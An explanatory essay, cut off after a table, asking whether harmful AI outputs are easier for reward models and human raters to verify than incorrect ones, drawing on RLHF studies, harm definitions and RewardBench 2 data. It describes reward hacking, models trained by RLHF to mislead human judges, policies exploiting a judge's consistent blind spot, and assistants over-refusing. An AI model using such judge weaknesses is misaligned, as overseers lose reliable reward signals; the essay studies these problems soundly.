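# Whether harmful AI outputs are easier for judges to verify than correct ones

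## What does it mean to say that harm is easier to verify than correctness?

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further by having a judge, either a person or another model, rate its outputs. This training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. Developers want outputs to be correct, useful and harmless, so judges have to rate them for all three. One claim is that harm is easier to judge than correctness, because people can usually recognize harm on sight but may miss a factual or technical error if they lack the relevant knowledge. If that is right, a model should be less able to fool judges about harm than about correctness, and developers could trust harmlessness training more than training for correctness or general helpfulness.

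### How a judge's score becomes training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The policy is the model under training. In the feedback step it typically writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People cannot rate every answer that a long training run produces, so developers fit a reward model, an automated judge that imitates the human choices and whose score serves as the training signal. When developers fit it to comparisons like these, they also call it a preference model. It gives each answer a number r, and the fitting adjusts those numbers until they predict the choices:

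probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but they set it so low that they suspected it made no difference. Whether an answer is true affects this process only through the judge's assessment, so a false answer that the judge rates as highly as a true one earns the same reward.

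Some judges are simple programs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek checked final answers in mathematics against known results and ran code against test cases. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's mistakes to get a higher score.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model that names an app for doing so. The app does not exist, but a judge needs neither that knowledge nor any expertise to recognise the response as harmful.

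For correctness, one example is a question about how American presidential elections work, from the RLHF study by Bai and colleagues. One answer is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a fluent account that wrongly puts the Electoral College at 270 electors and the number needed to win at 250, when there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270. A judge who doesn't remember these numbers would see a decent explanation, and the study's preference models scored it much higher than the first answer.

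This pair of examples makes the claim look stronger than it is. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company behind both studies, wrote the election answer by hand, so it was probably unlike the model-written text used to train the preference models. A different pair would support the opposite claim, such as a wrong sum that any calculator can catch and a page of microbiology whose danger only a specialist would notice.

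### Why laboratories score helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Developers already score harm separately, but historically they did so because harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness, not because harm is easier to verify. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set the goal of an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and noted that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user wants help with something dangerous.

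The following year Bai and colleagues collected separate data for those two goals. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. A preference model trained on only one of these datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other, meaning that it usually preferred the wrong reply. One would expect this if the better reply tends to be the compliant one in the helpfulness data and the refusal in the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by training a single preference model on a mixture of the two datasets, and larger models handled the mixture better than small ones.

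Meta went further in *Llama 2* (2023) and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It gave practical reasons: the two objectives sometimes trade off, annotators can follow more specific instructions when they rate one quality at a time, and a single reward model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from innocent ones as well as pick the better reply.

Separate scoring is still in use, though developers combine the scores in different ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used rules to check correctness, a helpfulness model trained on pairs of answers, and a safety model trained on single answers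 labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness persists, at least in small models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, some for one objective and some for both. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the model trained for both also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues saw the trade-off ease with size, so these figures probably overstate the problem for larger judges.

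So laboratories separated the scores because the objectives conflict. The conflict concerns preferences and would exist even if harm were the harder of the two to judge.

Helpfulness is also a poor stand-in for correctness. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A high helpfulness score in that data therefore does not show that the content was true. The same study remarks that harmlessness is probably "easier to learn than helpfulness", but this is about how easily a policy can learn to be harmless, not how easily a judge can verify harm. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts just by declining to answer, and some early versions over-optimized for this and recommended therapy whenever users showed any displeasure.

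In Constitutional AI, its method of training from written principles, Anthropic used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, having found that models identify harm better as they grow more capable. *Constitutional AI* notes that the researchers could have mixed human and AI labels for both, and that they left out human harm labels to demonstrate the technique. The split therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement about which task is safe to automate.

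### Three claims under one slogan

"Harm is easier to verify" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them often does duty for the others.

The spotting claim is that judges will catch a larger share of harmful answers than of wrong ones. The wifi and election examples illustrate this version.

The certification claim is that a harm judge's approval is stronger evidence that an answer is harmless than a correctness judge's approval is evidence that an answer is correct. Some answers are very easy to certify as harmless, especially refusals. *AlphaAlign* (2025) relies on this for its "verifiable safety reward", which rewards refusals of malicious requests and penalizes refusals of benign ones. Such a check requires a label on the request and a way to recognize a refusal. It can skip examining what a non-refusing answer would enable someone to do, which is the hard part of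 certifying such an answer as harmless.

The training claim is that a judge of harm loses less accuracy than a judge of correctness when a policy is trained to maximize the judge's score. Such training can mislead judges of correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), it raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points while barely improving their correctness. Tests on a fixed set of outputs cannot show whether judges of harm hold up better, because they cannot reveal a failure that appears only under optimization. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated safety judges, whose published evaluations mostly rely on such tests.

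The spotting claim could be true while the training claim is false. Suppose a judge catches 99 of every 100 harmful answers that the current policy writes, and the one it misses always has the same bland clinical tone. This judge would do very well on a test set, but a policy trained on its scores would only have to learn to write harmful answers in that tone. The reverse is also possible, because a mediocre judge whose mistakes are random gives the policy no pattern to learn. The training claim matters most to anyone who wants to train on a judge's score. It also takes the most work to test, since someone has to run the training and then check the results with a better judge.

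### A low rate of remaining harm proves less than it seems to

The spotting and certification claims come apart for a simpler reason, which is arithmetic. The numbers here are invented.

A model writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of harmful outputs before the judge filters or trains anything, is therefore 5%. Counting the harmful answers requires a gold label for each answer, meaning the verdict that testers treat as true. A judge then reads all 1,000 answers and passes 5 of the 50 harmful ones. These are misses, so the miss rate is 10%. The judge also rejects 5% of the 950 harmless answers, which are false alarms, leaving 902.5 harmless answers on average. Of the 907.5 answers that pass, 5 are harmful, or about 0.55%.

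Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a judge of correctness misses 30% of them and has the same false-alarm rate. About 17% of the answers that pass are then wrong. Most of the gap between 17% and 0.55% comes from the difference in base rates, so the gap alone is not strong evidence that harm is easier to verify.

| Invented case | Bad outputs per 1,000 | Miss rate | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs that pass | Bad share of all that pass |
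|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 50 | 10% | 5 | 902.5 | 0.55% |
| Error, weaker judge | 400 | 30% | 120 | 570 | 17.4% |
| Error, equally good judge | 400 | 10% | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| Harm, weaker judge | 50 | 30% | 15 | 902.5 | 1.6% |

If a judge of correctness is exactly as good as the judge of harm, 6.6% of the answers it passes are still wrong, twelve times the figure for harm. Comparing these figures can even make the worse judge look better. Suppose a judge of harm misses 30% of harmful answers and a judge of correctness misses 10% of wrong ones. The share of harmful answers among those the first judge passes is still lower than the share of wrong answers among those the second passes.

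For a base rate b, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the bad share of what passes is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

and b does a great deal of the work. Odds take it out. Before the judge reads anything, the odds of harm are 1 to 19, and among passed answers they are 1 to 180.5, so the judge has cut them by a factor of 9.5. For errors, the equally good judge cuts the odds from 1 to 1.5 down to 1 to 14.25, which is again a factor of 9.5. That factor is (1 − f)/m, and it describes the judge alone. Somebody who will deploy the passed answers cares about the share of bad ones left. Somebody who wants to know whether harm is easier to recognize should compare misses and false alarms.

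Real tests report the two kinds of mistake separately. Lee and colleagues found that one commercial safety judge confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and confidently rejected no harmless ones. That 11% miss rate is close to the invented figure, but it supports the claim that harm is easier to spot only if judges of correctness do worse on comparable material.

Base rates can also change while outputs remain just as hard to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, and measured whether the models' explanations helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and further training made the answers much more accurate, but the explanations became no more useful for catching errors, and sometimes less useful. A user of the newer models would see fewer mistakes and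 might wrongly conclude that mistakes had become easier to catch.

### Who decides what counts as harmful or correct

Every miss rate depends on gold labels, which are more reliable for some questions than for others. An arithmetic problem has a definite answer, but to label harm, testers usually rely on the judgment of experts or annotators, and people disagree. Askell and colleagues called honesty "more objective than helpfulness and harmlessness", and observed that what people consider harmful varies with culture, with who is using the assistant and with the time and place. This is evidence against the claim that harm is easier to verify, but miss rates do not show it, because a judge can agree perfectly with a panel that another panel would overrule. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) used no gold labels and measured only how consistent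 judges were with themselves and with each other, so its results are evidence about the judges' reliability but not about whether any of them was right.

Verifying correctness outside mathematics has the same difficulty. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) checks the judge used in training against a "golden" verifier, which is also a judge, and warns that agreement between the two does not establish that either is correct.

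The definition of harm can also settle the comparison before anyone tests it. The annotators in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had instructions to rank outputs by harmfulness and to exclude all factual errors and misinformation. Under that rule, a wrong drug dose doesn't count as harm, so a judge of harm doesn't need to know pharmacology. If a wrong dose does count as harm, judging harm in such cases requires judging correctness.

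## Why might harm be easier to recognize, and where does the argument fail?

A judge can identify an answer as harmful from a single passage. If the fourth paragraph of a long reply tells the user to hurt someone, the judge can stop reading there. Recognizing that harm takes no expertise, whereas spotting an error may require knowledge the judge lacks, as in the election example, or a calculation that takes far longer than reading the answer.

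Overt harm, which is visible in the text itself, is also hard to disguise. An insult hurts because the reader recognizes it as one, so a policy that learned to write insults nobody noticed would mostly have learned to write harmless text. Errors, by contrast, do the most damage when nobody notices them. Training that favours whatever the judge misses should therefore remove insults and preserve errors. This is probably the best argument for trusting judges of harm. It works whenever the judge reads a text roughly as its target would, but less well for coded abuse that the target understands and the judge doesn't.

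### One false step also condemns a proof

The point about single passages also applies to errors, since one false step invalidates a proof and one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Developers have used this in training. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that OpenAI had trained a reward model on human feedback about every step of a proof. He said this worked much better than rewarding correct solutions alone, but he was unsure whether it would stay competitive in the long run.

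One harmful passage makes an output harmful, and one false claim makes it incorrect. Showing that an output is harmful or incorrect therefore takes only one example, while showing that it is harmless or correct requires checking all of it. Harm can look easier to recognize simply because people compare finding harm with confirming correctness. A fair comparison would be between finding harm and finding errors, or between confirming harmlessness and confirming correctness.

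Suppose that four friends ate out and one of them, Tom, left without paying. A model that can read their messages gives one of the others this advice:

> The bill was £96, so each of the four of you owes £26. If Tom won't pay, break his windows. He usually gets home at about eleven. The restaurant opened in 1931.

Both flaws take a few seconds to spot, and either is enough to fail the answer. "Break his windows" encourages a crime, and £96 divided by four is £24. If anything, the verdict on the sum is firmer, because someone could claim the line about the windows was a joke.

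If the sum is corrected and the sentence about the windows is deleted, the judge still has to look up when the restaurant opened and ask someone who knows Tom about his habits to certify that the rest is correct. Certifying that it is harmless requires thinking about what a reader might do with it. The time Tom usually gets home is useful both to a friend who wants £24 and to someone who wants to ambush him. The words are the same in both cases, so the judge would need to know who is asking and why.

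A judge also cannot always stop at the first passage that looks harmful. A threat may come from the villain of a short story, just as a false statement may come from a list of common misconceptions, and the judge has to read on to find out.

So the logic of the task doesn't make harm easier to recognize, but the number of flaws might. Suppose a judge misses each bad sentence 30% of the time, independently of the others. A rant with five abusive sentences then gets past the judge about once in 400 times, while a proof with one false step gets past 30% of the time. The judge is no better at spotting abuse than false steps, but the rant gives it more chances. This advantage would disappear if training taught the policy to write only one abusive sentence per answer.

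Certifying that an output is harmless can be harder than certifying that it is correct, because the judge may have to think of the possible harms first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a specification to an existing text from writing the specification, which has to be generated from scratch. A judge checking a proof knows to check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and a judge with a list of forbidden content also knows what to look for. But a judge who must decide whether any harm could come of a text has to imagine the harms before looking for them, and will miss any that don't come to mind.

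### Harm in the words and harm in the effects

People can recognize an incitement such as "Break his windows" from the text alone, because it is objectionable whoever reads it. Other answers do harm only through their effects, which the judge has to predict because they haven't happened yet. For example, an answer that says what time Tom gets home does harm only if somebody uses it to hurt him.

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is about effects. An action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula, which in simplified form is:

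expected harm of an action = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action))

Here U(action) is how well off a person is after the action, and U(default) is how well off the same person would have been after some default, such as no treatment. Taking the maximum with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

The example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

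| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, even though both treatments have the same survival rate. Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

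Suppose a model recommends one of these drugs to a patient and explains that eight in ten people who take it recover. The statistic is true of both drugs. A judge of correctness can confirm it from the trial results, but a judge of harm can't tell from the same results whether the drug kills people who would have lived without it. A bigger trial that recorded only survival wouldn't help, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. In this case the factual claim is easier to verify than the harm.

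A judge who knows how the drug works, such as a pharmacologist or perhaps a language model, could still get the answer right. But that judge would be relying on expertise, and the original argument was that recognizing harm takes little expertise.

Richens and colleagues also proved a result about training on what they call factual objectives, which score the situation, the action and the outcome but leave out what would have happened otherwise. Learned reward models are normally factual. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the highest-scoring behaviour needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. This holds even if developers retrain the system after the change. The proof assumes only that people's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. It shows that a damaging change exists but not how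 likely one is, so it is a weak reason to expect any particular reward model to fail. However, a judge that scores only text has even less information than the objectives in the theorem, which can include what actually happened.

Their example with real data uses a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. Researchers had fitted the model to randomized trials. A lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%, compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, which no trial can observe. Still, a judge who looked only at average improvement would have preferred the more harmful dose.

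### The same facts can support different verdicts

The formula needs a default, and people can disagree about the default even when they agree about everything that happened. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes a default in a rival definition. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some alternative and also worse than a default level of well-being. The paper's simplest example is a diner who leaves no tip, in two countries where the causal story and the sums of money are the same. The diner harms an American waiter, who depends on tips and almost always gets one, but merely fails to benefit a waiter in a European country where waiters don't expect tips.

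An omission can also count as harm under this definition, so a refusal could harm a user who was entitled to expect help. Developers usually treat refusal as a safe answer that is always available.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the judge considers. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and swerves into a safety fence, injuring Bob, its driver. The manufacturer says that the only other option was a worse crash. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If being uninjured is the default, they find that the car harmed Bob on either account. But it "strictly" harmed him only if alerting him was a real option and he is right that he would have steered clear. Their definition helps identify where the manufacturer and Bob disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

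A simple counterfactual test also has trouble when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the test implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which few people would accept. Both groups have technical ways to handle such cases. The same problem arises in deciding whether a chatbot does harm by giving out instructions that the user would have found on another website.

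The two definitions can conflict even when all the facts are known. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the original illness. Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action, so if following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, which is one reason they use a default level of well-being instead. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple cases. Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but expect the cases that matter to involve few variables.

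Judges also have to look outside the text to check whether an answer is true, such as a claim that a restaurant opened in 1931. But the opening date is already settled when the judge reads the answer, and someone may have written it down. The answer's effects lie in the future and depend on who reads it, and nobody will ever have a record of what would have happened without it. Predictions are an exception, since a judge of correctness also has to wait for the outcome.

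### Evaluation may be easier than generation without favouring harm

One argument that harm is easier to recognize rests on a more general claim, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Wei gives the example of a sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: it takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* calls the general claim the working premise of several current methods, including reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and the practice of generating many answers and keeping the best.

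*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check solutions can also find them by trying one candidate after another, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids this search. Whether some shortcut could always avoid the search is the open problem of P versus NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to accurately verify Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, without being able to produce them.

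Leike makes a broad case for the thesis in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike also concedes that getting a paper into NeurIPS may not be the same as advancing science.

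The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how far the thesis extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of the difference between their views of AI comes from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy, a stronger claim than that verifying them is easier than finding them. An earlier discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, contains the main arguments on both sides. Leike wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate the results. One commenter objected that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking quality once people optimize for it.

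The defender replied that the size of this problem varies by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, the defender said, people recognize good work much more easily than they produce it, while the gap is smaller in fields that rest on complicated judgments. The critic answered that the fields where recognition is much easier are the ones with precise formulations of their central concepts. The defender countered that a precise formulation is itself easier to recognize than to invent, and that recognition can be nontrivial without being as hard as generation.

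Another commenter illustrated the objection with numbers. If 2^200 possible texts look like promising proposals to a reviewer and only 2^100 of those are correct, a text chosen purely because it looks promising has one chance in 2^100 of being correct. The defence was that this treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. Fooling someone may be easiest when the evaluation is short, but with more time and informed critics pointing out flaws, doing good work may become easier than faking it. Both sides agreed that the main question is whether becoming a better evaluator helps much before one is nearly perfect.

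The counting argument gives a different result for harm because harmless texts are common among texts that look harmless, whereas correct solutions to hard problems are rare among texts that look correct. This difference comes from base rates, not from the judge's ability to recognize harm. On the critic's view, harm should be difficult to evaluate wherever it lacks a precise formulation, and the rival definitions above suggest that harm in effects lacks one. On the defender's view, the difficulty depends on the kind of harm. Neither view implies that harm is easier to judge than a mathematical error.

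The general thesis that evaluation is easier than generation can't imply that harm is easier to recognize than correctness, because it compares checking something with producing it, while the claim about harm compares two kinds of checking. Suppose a chemist needs 100 hours to design a safe industrial process and ten hours to check that one is safe, while an accountant needs an hour to draw up a set of accounts and five minutes to check them. Evaluation is easier than generation in both cases, but checking for harm takes 120 times as long as checking for error. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) lists both factual accuracy and safety as constraints that make generation harder than unconstrained writing, which can be true whichever of the two is easier to check.

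For harmlessness taken alone, the thesis may even be backwards, because harmless text can be easier to write than to verify. Writing "Good morning" takes no skill, but certifying that an arbitrary page of chemistry is harmless may take a specialist. Similarly, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that generation gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows, because the generator needs only one of them, while the verifier has to handle borderline cases. Language models are sometimes better at generating than verifying when the standard is correctness, too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a study in which they were better at writing oracles, the checks that decide whether a program behaved correctly, than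 at classifying which oracles were right.

A judge can avoid this problem by rejecting anything that is hard to assess. In the discussion of his post, Leike considers it tolerable to wrongly reject research proposals, since a model can always produce more. But when the judge is screening for harm, the same policy leads to over-refusal, and a user with an honest question about chemistry gets no answer.

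Some of the exceptions that Leike admits to his own principle are cases of harm. He mentions nutritional supplements, which may contain contamination that buyers can't detect without expensive lab equipment, and code that might contain malware, which a reviewer can't safely run to see what it does. Judges of harm often face the same problem. They can test an ordinary program, but they can't ethically give a patient advice that may be dangerous to find out whether it hurts him. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, which favors mathematics and code over most questions about real-world harm.

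Assistance can help with both kinds of judgment. Leike (2023) noted in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is much easier to confirm once another model has pointed it out. A judge who missed the danger in Tom's timetable would probably also see it after a hint. But Leike also warned that people's ability to reliably evaluate hard tasks doesn't grow as AI improves, so an unaided judge falls further behind. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are contrived models for which no filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

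Leike's talk also described an experiment that could compare harm and error directly. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a real answer, then show each judge only one version to see whether the judge finds the flaw. They could plant a false claim in one copy and a harmful suggestion in another. They would still have to decide what makes the harmful suggestion as subtle as the false claim.

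## Do judges do better on harm than on correctness?

Reward models usually do better on harm, at least when they score a fixed set of answers and no policy is being trained against them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 judges on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the judge gets a point for scoring the good one highest, so guessing would earn 25%.

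The table gives percentages for four of the 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list, and a simple average for all 21. "Focus" is the ability to tell an answer to the question from an answer to a slightly different question. "Precise instructions" are constraints on form, such as "Answer without the letter u".

| Judge | Safety | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
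| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), the overall leader | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 91.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| Average of 21 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 47.0 | 92.7 |

All 21 judges scored higher on safety than on factuality, and 20 of them scored higher on safety than on math. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 1.7 points higher on math, but there were only 183 math prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. Malik and colleagues note that commercial providers' content filters may have blocked some of the safety requests, which would make the safety scores of Gemini and Claude too low.

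On average, these judges picked a wrong answer for about 8% of the safety prompts, 23% of the factual ones and 28% of the math ones. The safety prompts test something narrower than the ability to spot harm, so these results support the spotting claim less strongly than they appear to.

### The safety prompts reward a preference for refusals

In one safety prompt, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The good answer declines and mentions the risk of infection, and the three bad answers give instructions. In all 450 safety prompts, one answer declines, at least in part, and three comply. A reward model that had learned only to prefer refusals would get a nearly perfect safety score. It would lose no points there for over-refusal, because complying is never the right answer.

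A harder test would give the judge several answers that are all meant to help, one of which contains something dangerous. Once a policy has learned to refuse obviously harmful requests, the judge will mostly face this harder task.

Malik and colleagues also chose prompts on which people were likely to agree. They left out several categories where people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective matters, and checked every remaining item by hand. Most recent models refused these requests, so they had to get many of the bad answers from weak or deliberately unrestricted models, or coax them from models that would normally refuse. A judge built on a recent model will probably recognize the problem too, since most such models already refuse the requests.

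The focus scores are a useful comparison because focus has nothing to do with harm. One prompt is a request for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers discuss its environmental effects or American public opinion instead. Twelve of the 21 judges did better on focus than on safety, and the two averages are almost equal. In both domains, a judge can usually find the right answer from the gist, so high scores probably reflect how different the answers are from one another.

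### The factual prompts require closer reading

Factual errors can be buried in otherwise sound answers. In a question about cricket, one bad answer invents a scoring rule and another gives the wrong number of innings. Malik and colleagues collected some answers by sampling models normally and others by telling the models to make subtle mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

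This filter could have raised or lowered the factuality score. Questions that two capable models disagree on are probably harder than average, so removing them made the factuality test easier and narrowed the gap between safety and factuality. But if both models made the same mistake, the question stayed in with a wrong answer marked as right, and a judge that knew the right answer lost a point. The researchers checked every safety and math item by hand but only a sample of the factual ones, so more of these mistakes probably remained in the factual set.

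More than half of the factual items contained planted errors. Judges found it harder to catch errors that models had made unprompted, so a test with only those errors would probably have produced a larger gap.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score suggests that the factual prompts measure more than the ability to spot errors. The researchers used the model as a filter, asking it to pick the most accurate answer, and kept only items where it picked the one marked as right. When they tested it as a judge, asking it to pick the best answer or rate each from 1 to 10, it scored 73.3% on those items. Random variation between runs may explain some of the drop, but a quarter of the items is a lot. More likely, Claude could often find the error when asked about accuracy but gave it too little weight when asked about overall quality. A developer who asked specifically about accuracy might therefore close part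 of the gap.

### Some errors are hard only for some judges

The judges averaged 47% on precise instructions, their lowest score in any domain. Yet this is the domain where correctness is easiest to verify if the judge is a program rather than a reward model. For example, a one-line program can check perfectly whether an answer contains the letter u, and Malik and colleagues used programs of this kind to produce the gold labels.

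Math shows the same pattern, but less strongly. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is good at math, judged math better than those built on 70B models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can work through a problem before giving a verdict, scored 12 points higher on math than the overall leader. Judges seem to check math well when they can do it well. Models have become much better at math since these tests in mid-2025, so the math scores are probably the most out of date.

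The size of the gap also depends on what the judge learned from. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two sets of preference data, one made for Tulu, a family of open models, and one that another team, Skywork, had curated. These are some of the results:

| Model that became the judge | Preference data | Safety | Factuality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 81.1 | 74.3 | 6.8 |
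| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 88.0 | 62.9 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu | 86.7 | 75.4 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 92.0 | 62.5 | 29.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Tulu | 83.1 | 79.6 | 3.5 |

The prompts are the same in every row, so task difficulty can't explain why the gap in one row is eight times the gap in another. But all 18 of the reward models that Malik and colleagues break down this way scored higher on safety than on factuality, whatever their base model and data. This consistency supports the spotting claim, but only for requests that are plainly harmful and answers that plainly refuse or comply.

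Other general benchmarks rank judges in much the same order. Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench, an older test that varies the style and length of the answers. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but overall scores can't show whether harm or error was harder for the judges to assess.

### People agree no more on harm than on helpfulness

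Human judges show much less of an advantage for harm. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers assessed answers to provocative questions from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, 62.39% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful, and 60.91% of the time on which was more harmless.

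The first two figures come from different tasks, so they don't by themselves show that harm is easier to judge. Putting an answer into one of two classes is often easier than choosing between two bad answers. When the crowdworkers did the same task for both qualities, they agreed slightly less about harm. This is more surprising because Ji and colleagues required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, which should have settled any pair with one of each.

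Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In BeaverTails, 44.64% of the labels were "safe" and 55.36% were "unsafe". Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.4464² + 0.5536² of the time, or 50.6%. Ji and colleagues report only raw agreement, but we can calculate a rough kappa from their figures if all annotators used the labels at similar rates and there were no ties in the rankings.

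| Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is more harmless? | 60.9% | 50% | 0.22 |

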